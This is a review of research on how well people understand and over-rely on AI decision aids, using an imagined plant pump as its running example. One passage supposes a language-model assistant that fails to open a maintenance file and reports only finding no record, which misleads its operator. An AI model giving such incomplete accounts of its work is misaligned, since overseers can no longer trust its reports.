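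The evidence that the explanation did harm is weak. The comparison of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the share of accepted suggestions that contained mistakes did not differ significantly between the groups. Only 42% of the people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others, although a statistical check found no sign that this explained the result. In a pilot with eight people, the difference was in the opposite direction, with mistakes in 11% of the suggestions accepted after the longer video and 22% of those accepted after the shorter one.

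The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that people can pass a test on how a system works and still fail to catch its errors. The longer video explained where suggestions came from but didn't warn viewers that two in five contained a mistake. Similarly, a course at pump B could explain how the network combines vibration and pressure but never mention debris. Operators could then get full marks in the final test without knowing anything about the tool's error boundary.

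### Predicting a chatbot's character

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested how well people could predict the behaviour of a chatbot they had configured themselves. Eighty people recruited online wrote a system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour) for an emotional-support chatbot. Before talking to it, they rated from 0 to 10 how strongly it would show each of eight traits, such as empathy or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

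The researchers compared these ratings with scores that they calculated from the activity inside the language model. To measure empathy, for example, they had the model answer questions under instructions to be compassionate and under instructions to be detached. They averaged the model's internal activations in each case, and the difference between the two averages gave a direction, b, that represents empathy. The score for a participant's prompt is then:

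s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

Here a stands for the activations at the end of the prompt, and s measures how far they lie in the direction of empathy. The researchers rescaled the scores to compare them with the ratings, and split each trait into two opposites, such as "honest" and "sycophantic". One of the 16 opposites, "toxic", never appeared, which left 15 to analyse.

For all 15 traits, participants who gave higher ratings tended to have prompts with higher scores, so they had some idea of what their instructions would do. But for 11 of them, the average rating differed significantly from the average score. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious.

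The size of these errors depends on the rescaling, because a rating of 8 out of 10 and a score of 0.8 need not mean the same thing. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting such coarse ratings may have made people look less accurate than they were. More seriously, they did not compare the ratings with the chatbots' behaviour in conversation. They checked the scores against prompts written to express each trait at different levels, and found a strong relationship for five traits but a weak one for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The study shows that people's expectations differed from a measurement inside the model, which is only indirect evidence that people would mispredict the model's behaviour.

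The experiment also shows that self-ratings can provide little evidence of understanding. About half of the participants saw a chart of their chatbot's scores before they talked to it. They rated the chart 6.0 out of 7 for helpfulness, and afterwards they trusted their chatbot slightly more than the other participants did (5.6 against 5.1 out of 7), but they felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. They did not rate the traits again after seeing the chart, so the study cannot show whether their predictions improved. If a vendor relied on similar self-ratings to test a new display at pump B, it could truthfully advertise that operators found the display helpful without any evidence that they understood the tool better.

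### Participants and stakes

None of these experiments tested professional operators on a tool that they used at work.

| Experiment | Participants | Time with the system | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues' box game | Online workers | 150 rounds | A few cents a round |
| Popowski and colleagues | 1,250 people online | About 20 minutes | 10 cents for each correct answer above half |
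| Han and colleagues | 45 people online | Up to 40 minutes | Points in a game |
| *From Use to Oversight* | 48 people in person | Up to 20 minutes of writing | Nothing beyond the quality of a practice letter |
| Karny and colleagues | 80 people online | 10 minutes of conversation | Nothing |

Operators could do better than these participants because they know the plant and may use a tool for years. Schrills and Franke (2020) point out in *How to Answer Why* that people typically form their mental model of an AI system from what they observe while using it, and 20 minutes allows little observation. Operators could also do worse, because they rarely learn straight away whether a diagnosis was right and they have other work to do while the tool runs. Higher stakes might make them more careful, but none of these experiments tested this.

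A plant therefore should not expect its operators to match any particular score from these studies. The ways these tests can mislead are more likely to carry over. Conditions such as rain and debris occur together in plant records, as likes and retweets do on social media, so an operator can also be right for the wrong reason.

### Where the right answers come from

An assessor also needs an answer key. The tool's own account of its reasoning can serve as one only if it is correct, and post-hoc explanations can be wrong. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes an explanation's correctness, meaning how well it matches the underlying model, from the accuracy of the user's mental model. Suppose the tool's explanation names outlet pressure when the diagnosis depended on motor current. An assessor who used that explanation would take marks from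 an operator who had worked out the role of motor current from a year of experience, and give them to one who had memorised the explanation.

Language models can describe their own work, but their descriptions may leave out something important. Suppose an assistant built on such a model cannot open the maintenance file for pump B and reports only that it found no record of clogged screens. An operator who concludes that the assistant read the file is wrong, but a test that used the assistant's report as its answer key would mark the operator right. A log of the files the assistant opened would show that it did not read this one.

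The right source of correct answers depends on the question. Logs show what the tool reported, and rerunning it on altered readings shows what it responds to. Checking whether a diagnosis was true is harder, because somebody has to inspect the pump. Most plants would do this only after an alarm, so their records would contain the tool's false alarms but few of the faults it missed. An operator who believed that the tool never misses a diffuser fault could then get full marks when scored against those records. To test that belief, the plant would also have to inspect some pumps that the tool had reported as healthy.

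## Laboratory experiments on over-reliance in simulated plants

In a simulated plant, researchers decide which faults occur and when the tool is wrong. They therefore know whether a diagnosis is right without waiting for an inspection, and can count how often people follow bad advice. They can also randomly assign participants to different training or displays, so a large difference in behaviour between the groups is probably due to the training or display.

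### Measuring over-reliance

An operator who relies too much on the tool at pump B may follow its wrong advice, for example to stop the pump because of clogged screens. Researchers call this a commission error. In an omission error, the operator misses a fault, such as a cracked diffuser, because the tool raised no alarm.

Commission errors are easy to count, but nobody can make one until the tool is wrong. In some experiments the tool gives only one wrong diagnosis, at the end of the session, so each participant supplies a single yes or no. Researchers therefore also measure checking. They work out which readings a person would need in order to verify a diagnosis, then record how many the person looks at before accepting it:

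checking score = necessary readings examined / all necessary readings

Suppose ruling out a false diffuser alarm takes four readings: outlet pressure, vibration, motor current and the pressure drop across the intake screens. An operator who checks only outlet pressure has checked one of the four and scores 0.25. Researchers call insufficient checking "complacency", and the score can reveal this risky habit while the tool is still giving correct diagnoses.

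Neither measure shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which asked people to decide first, showed them the AI's advice and then let them revise their answer. This allows researchers to calculate two scores:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected / all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

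relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Low relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) gives counts that make a good worked example, although its 108 participants answered questions about meals for people with diabetes.

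| Situation | Ended with the right answer | Ended with a wrong answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person first wrong, AI right | 200 | 281 | Relative AI reliance = 200 / 481 = 0.42 |
| Person first right, AI wrong | 109 | 94 | Relative self-reliance = 109 / 203 = 0.54 |

When participants had first given the right answer and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their answer nearly half the time. When they had first been wrong and the AI was right, they still ended with a wrong answer more than half the time. As a group, they relied on the AI both too much and too little. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, but they would have reached 77.5% if they had accepted all of the AI's answers.

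A cruder measure would count every wrong final answer that followed wrong advice, which happened in 358 of 486 cases (74%). But in 264 of those 358 cases, the person had been wrong from the start, so the advice may have made no difference.

Relative self-reliance excludes those 264 cases, which is a drawback at pump B. An operator who also mistakes clogged screens for a diffuser fault never starts with the right answer, so their false stops would not affect the score. Asking people for their own answer first may also make them think harder than they would in a control room, where the alarm and the diagnosis arrive together.

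### Trust ratings and the pasteurisation plant

Much of the early research on trust in automation used a simulated pasteurisation plant, which participants could run automatically or by hand. In 1992, Lee and Moray found that a single failure could considerably reduce operators' trust. In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), Muir and Moray examined how much operators said they trusted the automation and how much they used it.

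Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, report that their group had failed to replicate Muir and Moray's sequence, in which trust rests at first on faith, then on the machine's dependability and finally on its predictability. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. If Muir and Moray's sequence were right, an experienced operator's strong trust in a machine would be some evidence that the operator could predict it.

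A trust questionnaire would cost much less than an experiment with deliberate failures, but it does not measure reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the relationship between trust and reliance is not linear, so a rise in trust need not bring an equal rise in reliance. Raees and Papangelis add that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. At pump B, an operator who overlooks debris, as the tool does, would see the tool agree with their diagnosis on the nights when both were wrong. A single rating for the whole tool would also hide any difference between bearing and diffuser faults.

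### Training with deliberate failures

Researchers in Berlin studied over-reliance with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Its five subsystems normally keep oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits automatically. When a valve sticks or a sensor fails, an automated aid called AFIRA raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends what to do. Participants can check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. The software logs each click and shows the reading for ten seconds. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a flashing icon, so checking competes with other work.

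AFIRA does the same job as the tool at pump B, though it is not a learning system. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used it to test whether people rely on an aid less after seeing it fail. Some of their 24 participants saw AFIRA give wrong diagnoses during training, while the rest heard only that it might fail. Those who had seen the failures later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that when AFIRA eventually gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 21% of participants followed it. Those who followed it had generally checked less than the others.

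Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, ran a similar experiment with missed alarms. They trained 24 engineering students on ten faults and later excluded one student. AFIRA missed two of the ten faults for one group and detected all ten for the other. The researchers warned both groups that AFIRA could fail and told them to cross-check. In the test that followed, AFIRA handled 11 of 14 faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

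| Error in the test | Only warned about failures | Had experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that AFIRA missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that AFIRA missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning reduced over-reliance far less than experiencing a missed alarm did. The warned group then learned about as much from a single miss during the test as the others had learned from training. Plants have good reason to include missed alarms in training, since an operator who first learns from a real one may lose a pump.

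Training with missed alarms did not protect people from the wrong diagnosis. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had found that people who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the plant more closely when AFIRA gave no alarm. Participants seem to have judged the alarms and the diagnoses separately. Muir and Moray, by contrast, had found that distrust spread from one function to another. If the Berlin results hold at pump B, a course that included only false diffuser alarms would not teach operators to look for bearing faults that the tool misses.

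These groups had only about a dozen people each, so a few individuals could change the percentages considerably. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students. The students first trained for about four hours and had to pass a test in diagnosing faults without AFIRA. The researchers told them that AFIRA was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should always cross-check. Half saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the experiment. AFIRA then gave everyone either five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

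Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure (20%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (5%). The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. Among students with no earlier failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and three of 22 after twenty, so the students showed no sign of growing more careless over two hours of correct diagnoses.

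Trust ratings would have been a poor guide to how much students checked. Among students who worked the full two hours without an early failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but the share of necessary readings they examined did not change significantly. An assessor who looked only at the ratings might have expected checking to decline. These students examined 92% of the necessary readings on average, against 97% for students who had seen an early failure.

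Reichenbach and colleagues also examined why 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had opened every reading they needed, so a log of opened screens would have shown their checking as complete. Four of them could not properly report what they had seen, which the researchers compare to "looking but not seeing". The fifth could report the contradictory readings but followed AFIRA anyway.

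In one experiment, 74% of participants followed wrong advice, compared with 20% of the students without an earlier failure in another. The difference is hard to explain because both experiments used AFIRA and engineering students. Participants in the first checked much less, examining only about 60% of the necessary readings. The simulations and training also differed, and nobody has isolated the cause. Neither percentage is therefore a good estimate of how often people in general over-rely on a diagnostic aid.

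Training with failures also leaves some over-reliance in place. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are compatible with this. Deliberate failures greatly reduced commission errors, but two of the 44 students who had seen a failure still followed the wrong diagnosis.

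Giving the tool less to do may not reduce over-reliance either. In another experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues compared a version of AFIRA that only diagnosed faults, one that also recommended actions, and one that carried out the actions once the person confirmed them. Complacency and automation bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did, although the researchers had expected the most automated version to cause the most over-reliance. That version made it harder for people to resume manual control after the aid failed. Limiting an AI tool to diagnosis may therefore preserve operators' manual skills without making them more likely to question the diagnosis.

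### Recent experiments with AI tools

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested an AI tool in a simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant. Their 47 participants were students with little knowledge of chemical engineering or control rooms. Everyone had on-screen procedures for handling alarms, and about half also had a box with the AI's suggestions. The AI identified the cause of a problem, picked out the relevant steps and sometimes recommended an exact setting for a valve or pump. It displayed that setting only if it fell within a range that a second model, built from expert knowledge, defined as reasonable.

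Participants with and without the AI were about equally successful at recovering the plant. Those with the AI reacted faster and followed the operating manual more closely, but did worse on a measure of how well they stabilised the whole system. Abbas and colleagues report lower situation awareness for the AI group in their results but higher in their conclusion, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

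This experiment cannot show whether participants over-relied on the AI, because the researchers treated its suggestions as optimal and used the gap between a suggested setting and the participant's setting as a measure of error. Someone who copied every suggestion without thinking would have scored perfectly on that measure. Eye-tracking showed that some participants looked only at the AI's suggestions, while others compared them with the procedures. One participant who compared them took longer to recover the plant than one who relied on the AI alone. When the advice is always right, checking takes time and brings no benefit, so such a trial tends to favour people who do not check.

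Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, recruited 134 people who make decisions in industry. Each completed three increasingly complex manufacturing tasks using either a dashboard or an assistant based on a large language model. The assistant reduced perceived workload and saved time on the easier tasks, but these advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither interface was consistently more accurate.

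Figliè and colleagues measured intended reliance, meaning how willing participants said they were to rely on the system for later decisions. This was reasonable because the dashboard had no AI and gave no recommendations to accept or reject. Participants did not prefer the assistant as the sole basis for later decisions. That suggests some caution, but people who express caution in a questionnaire may still accept a wrong answer when they are busy.

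*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on AI explanations. The study used an AI that combined network traffic with flight data to look for cyberattacks on drones. Fifty-seven people with some experience of AI each reviewed the same 20 alerts, of which the AI got 14 right and six wrong. They made a decision, used the interface they were given and could then change their decision.

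One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another had a dashboard that showed which data had influenced the verdict, what would have changed it and what would happen if the user altered a value. The third group could get the same kinds of information by asking questions in a chat that ran on Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024.

| Result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
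| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

People with explanations made better decisions overall because they accepted more of the AI's correct verdicts. But they also abandoned far more of their own right answers when the AI was wrong. The chat group kept only about one in nine of these answers. Its overall accuracy was barely above the 70% it would have reached by accepting every verdict.

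Questionnaires alone would not have revealed the difference in self-reliance between the interfaces. Average trust was almost the same for the dashboard (4.20) and the chat (4.23), although relative self-reliance was more than twice as high with the dashboard. Users of the chat also rated their understanding slightly higher (3.78 against 3.68) and found its explanations more useful.

### Whether better understanding reduces over-reliance

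None of these experiments measured how well each participant could predict the tool's errors and compared that score with the participant's over-reliance, so they cannot directly show whether better understanding reduces over-reliance.

The Berlin training experiments come closest to showing that it does. People who had seen AFIRA fail were much less likely to miss a failure of the same kind. They may have understood the aid better, or they may only have become more cautious. The wrong diagnoses came without any warning sign comparable to debris in the river, so participants had no obvious error boundary to learn and could protect themselves only by checking every time. But general caution doesn't explain why people who had experienced missed alarms were no better at catching a wrong diagnosis, so they seem to have learned something specific about the alarms.

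Explanations have worked less well. In the drone experiment, participants accepted wrong verdicts more often when they were given explanations, and in the earlier experiment with writing assistants, people who knew more about how the assistant worked left more errors in their letters. Figliè and colleagues cite other research that links more elaborate explanations to stronger over-reliance. In their review, Raees and Papangelis classify two common methods, highlighting influential features and showing similar examples, as having no effect on appropriate reliance. They report better results from second opinions and from "cognitive forcing", which makes people stop and think before they accept an answer.

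Evidence on displaying an AI's confidence is mixed. Raees and Papangelis list uncertainty displays among the methods that had no effect. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy improved significantly when people saw the AI's confidence beside their own, but only 18 people used that display.

Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of checking against the value of a right answer, and over-rely less when that value is high enough. On this view, an explanation should help if it makes checking easier. The drone alerts involved many network and flight measurements, so accepting a fluent summary took far less effort than examining the data. At pump B, the advice "compare this with the screen gauge" would be much easier to act on than a chart of 30 influences on the diagnosis.

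The drone experiment's design also limits what it can show. The AI was wrong on 30% of the alerts, and the researchers chose some alerts on which it was wrong but highly confident, so that participants could not rely on its confidence figures. A well-designed industrial tool would give operators more useful warnings. The measure of each person's relative self-reliance used at most six alerts, and often fewer, because it counted only those the person had first judged correctly. Nguyen and colleagues report statistical tests across all three groups but no separate test of the chat against the dashboard. The evidence that explanations reduced self-reliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that the chat was worse than the dashboard.

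The drone interfaces showed which data had led the AI to its answers, including wrong ones. They did not explain when the AI tends to be wrong, so the experiment does not show that learning when a tool fails makes people rely on it too much.

### What students can show about experienced operators

Experiments on students can show what causes over-reliance, because researchers can choose at random who experiences a failure. Few plants would let them train half the operators badly for comparison. The Berlin experiments provide good evidence that seeing a failure changes how people check, at least for a few hours. They also show that someone can open the right reading and still miss what it means. There is no obvious reason why only students would do this, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts.

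The percentages are much less likely to carry over to real plants. An experienced operator knows the plant and may notice something suspicious on the screens before the tool raises an alarm, which should reduce over-reliance. But operators may also see a tool give correct diagnoses for years, and the fact that participants did not grow more careless over two hours is weak evidence about the effect of those years. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's participants, like the others in Berlin, faced the test failure soon after training, so it is also unclear how often a plant would have to repeat the deliberate failures.

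Checking was also unusually easy in AutoCAMS. Most diagnoses took two to four clicks to verify, while an operator at pump B may have to send a colleague outside in the rain. Operators are therefore probably less willing to check than the students were. However, the students received a fixed payment of €70 in the 2010 experiment and had no real equipment to damage. Operators have more reason to be careful, particularly if their procedures require a check.

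Using other participants does not necessarily solve the problem. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices, mostly for tasks such as judging reviews or identifying birds. The industrial decision-makers in Figliè and colleagues' experiment were closer to the intended users, but the experiment measured their intentions, not whether they accepted wrong advice. The participants in the drone experiment knew about AI but did not need experience operating drones.

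Participants in these experiments also made their decisions alone. In a control room, a supervisor or a second operator might question a false diffuser alarm before anyone stops the pump. A plant should not assume this safeguard will work, though, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

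## Simulator studies with professional operators

In a full-scope simulator, a computer model of a whole plant drives the panels of a replica control room, where a crew can work together. IFE, a Norwegian research institute, has three such simulators in its HAMMLAB laboratory. Professional crews operate the simulated plants while researchers choose the faults and watch from a gallery.

Professional operators are hard to recruit, so these experiments tend to be small. Most concern conventional automation, not tools that learned from data. In these experiments, "transparency" usually means only the information on the display. They can therefore test whether better displays help operators, but they provide less evidence of what operators understand.

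### Three experiments with nuclear crews

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators. It uses "transparency" to mean that operators can see on the interface what the automation is doing.

Two of the experiments covered automation that acts on individual components or groups of them. This includes controllers that hold a temperature, pressure or power level steady, interlocks that block unsafe actions, protections that keep values within safety limits, and automatic programs that switch components on or off in sequence. When these devices work well, they can hide a problem. If a tank leaks, for example, a controller may open the supply valve further and keep the level normal, so an operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong.

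The transparent interfaces showed automatic activity next to the components, added detailed displays for controllers and programs, and described in words what the automation was doing. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) includes the results in a review of 17 experiments. Crews with these interfaces responded faster to faults, detected more deviations in the plant, and rated the work as less demanding. The review gives the direction of these effects but not their size, because the statistics reported in the 17 experiments differed too much for a quantitative comparison.

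Operators also rated their situation awareness higher when messages named the failed equipment and gave the reason for the failure, but not when messages only named the equipment.

In the remaining experiment, an automated agent carried out the plant's start-up procedure. Separate displays showed its current step, any alerts, and its past and planned actions. Without these displays, crews had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings.

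| | Component experiments | Start-up experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the automation did | Controlled and protected individual components, and ran short sequences | Carried out the start-up procedure for the whole plant |
| Where operators saw its activity | Next to the components, on detailed displays and in messages | On separate displays for the agent |
| Response to faults | Faster | No clear benefit |
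| Detection of deviations | Better | Worse |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Higher only with messages that gave reasons | No difference |

*Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011) reprints the slides from a talk in which Jamieson described what appears to be the same agent. The agent worked towards 50% reactor power. If it met a problem, such as a fault in the steam that seals the turbine, it paused and held the plant steady until an operator solved the problem and pressed "Continue". Crews performed about as well overall with the agent as without it, but were worse at detecting problems.

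The operators nevertheless liked the design. They thought the displays gave a good overview and helped them predict the agent, and their trust in the automation rose. Their main complaints were that the agent's strategy was unclear while it was paused and that they had too little control. A plant that relied on a satisfaction survey would probably have bought the displays, and would not have learned that its crews were detecting fewer problems.

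### Why the benefit disappeared

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews in the start-up experiment could not monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This fits the results well because it explains why detection became worse instead of staying the same. Skraaning and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that showing operators how automation works can overload them.

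Separate displays cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the component experiments also had some. In those experiments, a crew could often see what a controller was doing while looking at the valve it controlled. The start-up displays held a long list of steps and plans, which the crew had to compare with readings elsewhere. The start-up experiment therefore changed both the kind of automation and the place where its activity appeared, and these results do not show which change mattered more. Showing the same agent's activity on the ordinary plant displays would help to separate the two effects.

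Other explanations account for less of the result. The slides in Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe a 2009 HAMMLAB experiment with the same start-up task. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, so they may have spent more time on the displays than they would have needed after a few months. The researchers also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios, which could have hidden a small benefit but would not by itself make detection worse. The start-up experiment also used a different measure of situation awareness from the component experiments, which might explain why awareness did not improve, but not why operators missed deviations.

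An AI agent that carries out procedures would resemble the start-up agent more than a controller or an interlock, so Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in assuming that transparency helps with such agents. The tool at pump B falls between the two. It covers only a few components, so the plant could show its diagnosis beside the pump. But the tool may display a fault that does not exist, whereas a display of a controller opening a valve is normally correct, so even the encouraging results may not apply to the tool.

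### Freezing the simulation

Many simulator studies measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. The researchers stop the simulation at a moment the operators cannot foresee and blank the screens. They ask questions about the situation, then restart the simulation and later compare the answers with its records. At pump B, the questions might be:

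- **What is happening:** is the outlet pressure rising, steady or falling?
- **What it means:** is the condenser getting enough cooling water?
- **What comes next:** will the plant have to reduce power within ten minutes?

The score is the percentage of questions the operator answers correctly, and researchers often report it separately for each of the three kinds of question.

An advantage of this method is that the simulator supplies the right answers. But because the screens are blank during the questions, it also tests memory. An experienced operator may not remember the exact pressure because they know where to find it, and will lose a mark. The questions may also draw attention to readings the operator had been ignoring, which could improve performance after the restart.

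An easier method is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which operators rate their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART ratings, and suggest that SART may reflect people's confidence in their awareness rather than the awareness itself. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found that objective and subjective measures of awareness correlated very poorly. It also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that the Autopilot driver-assistance system improved their awareness, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent.

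The component experiments measured situation awareness with SART, a scale on which operators rate their own awareness. The higher ratings for messages that gave reasons therefore show only that operators felt better informed. The faster responses and better detection are stronger evidence because they do not depend on self-ratings.

A good SAGAT score shows that an operator knows the state of the plant, but not that they have an accurate mental model of an AI tool. Adding questions about the tool helps only if the operator cannot answer them by remembering the display. An operator who has just read "low outlet pressure" can repeat it as the reason for the diagnosis without knowing when that reason is misleading.

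An assessor could instead use the pause to ask about a hypothetical event: "If debris blocked half of the intake screens now, what would the tool report, and would it be right?" The assessor could find out what the tool would report by running it on simulated readings, and would know whether that report was right because the simulator contains no broken diffuser. This would combine the realism of a simulator with the prediction tests described earlier.

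### Ship navigators

van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, tested 34 navigators with a system that steers ships to avoid collisions and groundings. The navigators had to interpret what the system displayed in 16 traffic situations, some more complex than others. Four versions of the display varied how much they saw of its decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

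The experiment was the last stage of a longer project. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they needed, then developed the displays in workshops with five. This preparation may partly explain why the displays worked better than those for the start-up agent, although the tasks also differed.

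More information improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic generally reduced their awareness, but the more transparent displays prevented it from reducing their comprehension of the system's reasoning. However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in using such displays when time is short.

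The navigators' task was to interpret the system, so the results do not show whether they would have stopped it from making a dangerous turn. A navigator may understand why the system plans to turn to starboard but not know which kinds of traffic tend to lead it to plan badly.

In six of the review's 17 experiments, people judged an agent's proposals. In five they supervised automation and could intervene, and in six they only watched. Transparency generally helped people judge proposals, without adding to their workload. It also tended to help those who supervised, except for the crews in the start-up experiment and people guiding a robot. The results for people who only watched were unclear.

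Few of the participants were professionals. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts. The review counts four as using experts, but two of those tested ordinary car drivers. The other two tested the nuclear operators and a group of airline pilots, who worked as ground staff and checked an automated planner's recommendations for diverting aircraft.

The pilots verified the plans less when the planner was more transparent. This may have been efficient, if the display already gave them what they needed to judge a plan, or it may have been the kind of insufficient checking that the Berlin experiments measured. The same doubt applies to the results of a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises. Transparency greatly improved accuracy and also improved speed and situation awareness, but it made people depend more on the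 automation.

### Tests of the SAT model

Eight of the 17 experiments used the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which divides displayed information into three tiers. The model predicts that adding tiers should improve people's awareness and performance. Skraaning and colleagues examined the tests available by 2020 and found the evidence too inconsistent to validate it:

- **Performance** sometimes improved as more tiers were added, but did not always follow the predicted trend.
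- **Trust** rose convincingly in one experiment, but in another only in certain blocks of the data.
- **Workload** mostly showed weak effects that were not statistically significant.
- **Situation awareness** went unmeasured in three of the experiments. One found no effect and another found several small ones.

Guznov and colleagues, whose experiment found no effect on awareness, had people supervise a simple robot as it followed a track. In one version, the robot's messages amounted to "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left." A fuller version added that the turn was meant to avoid a collision. Most people could have guessed that, so it is unsurprising that the addition did not help. The fuller messages increased reported workload, mainly on the questions about physical effort. Guznov and colleagues attributed this increase to the extra reading.

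This example points to a more general problem with the tiers, which specify a type of information but not whether it is useful. The designs also differed so much that a failed prediction might have been due to either the model or the display. Skraaning and colleagues therefore concluded that the model was neither verified, meaning that designers apply it consistently, nor validated, meaning that it predicts what people do. They also wanted experiments to include a baseline condition. Comparing a display with more tiers to one with fewer does not show how either compares with an ordinary display.

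Their report describes the effects on situation awareness in an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues as small, but gives them as η² = 0.6–0.7. η² (eta squared) is roughly the share of the variation in a score that the experimental condition accounts for. By a common convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large, so 0.6 would be extremely large. The decimal point is most likely misplaced, since 0.06 to 0.07 would be a modest effect. An assessor should not use the printed figure as evidence that transparency greatly improves awareness.

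### Confidence labels and handovers

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) also used the SAT model as a guide, but its participants were 131 undergraduates. A decision aid recommended which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, and it was right 75% of the time. The more transparent display showed how the aid had calculated its recommendation and how conditions such as rain would affect each vehicle. Students using this display made faster and more accurate decisions and reported less workload.

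About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These labels had no overall effect on accuracy. When the aid's stated confidence was lower, the students rejected more of both the wrong and the right recommendations, and were no better at telling them apart.

Professionals may react in the same way. The paper describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw an aid's confidence were less likely to over-rely on it, but many said they always disagreed with it when its confidence was low, even though it was sometimes right. If the operator at pump B did this whenever the tool's confidence fell below 60%, they would reject some false diffuser alarms but leave some broken diffusers running. They would still accept a false alarm that the tool reported with 87% confidence.

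*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes in its discussion of limitations that experiments with experts in more realistic settings have generally supported transparency, and it lists the nuclear experiments among them. The component experiments did support transparency, but the start-up experiment did not.

Results from Army pilots are also less favourable. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 qualified US Army aviators on a computer task that involved doing several jobs at once. Automation took over some of the work when a model estimated that the aviator's workload called for it. In some sessions the display showed the automation's state and its reasons for acting. The researchers also varied whether the automation took over by itself or waited for the aviator's agreement. Every aviator experienced all four combinations.

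The transparent display increased aviators' workload (η² = 0.35) and made them worse at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next (η² = 0.29). Voluntary handovers had a larger effect, helping aviators keep their understanding of the situation when control changed (η² = 0.58). They also helped aviators match their reliance to the automation. Transparency alone did not significantly increase trust.

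| Experiment | Participants | Effect of a more transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Skraaning and Jamieson, components | Licensed nuclear crews | Faster responses and better detection |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, start-up | Licensed nuclear crews | Worse detection |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues, ships | 34 navigators | Better awareness, but slower comprehension |
| Vogl and colleagues | 24 Army aviators | Higher workload and poorer awareness |
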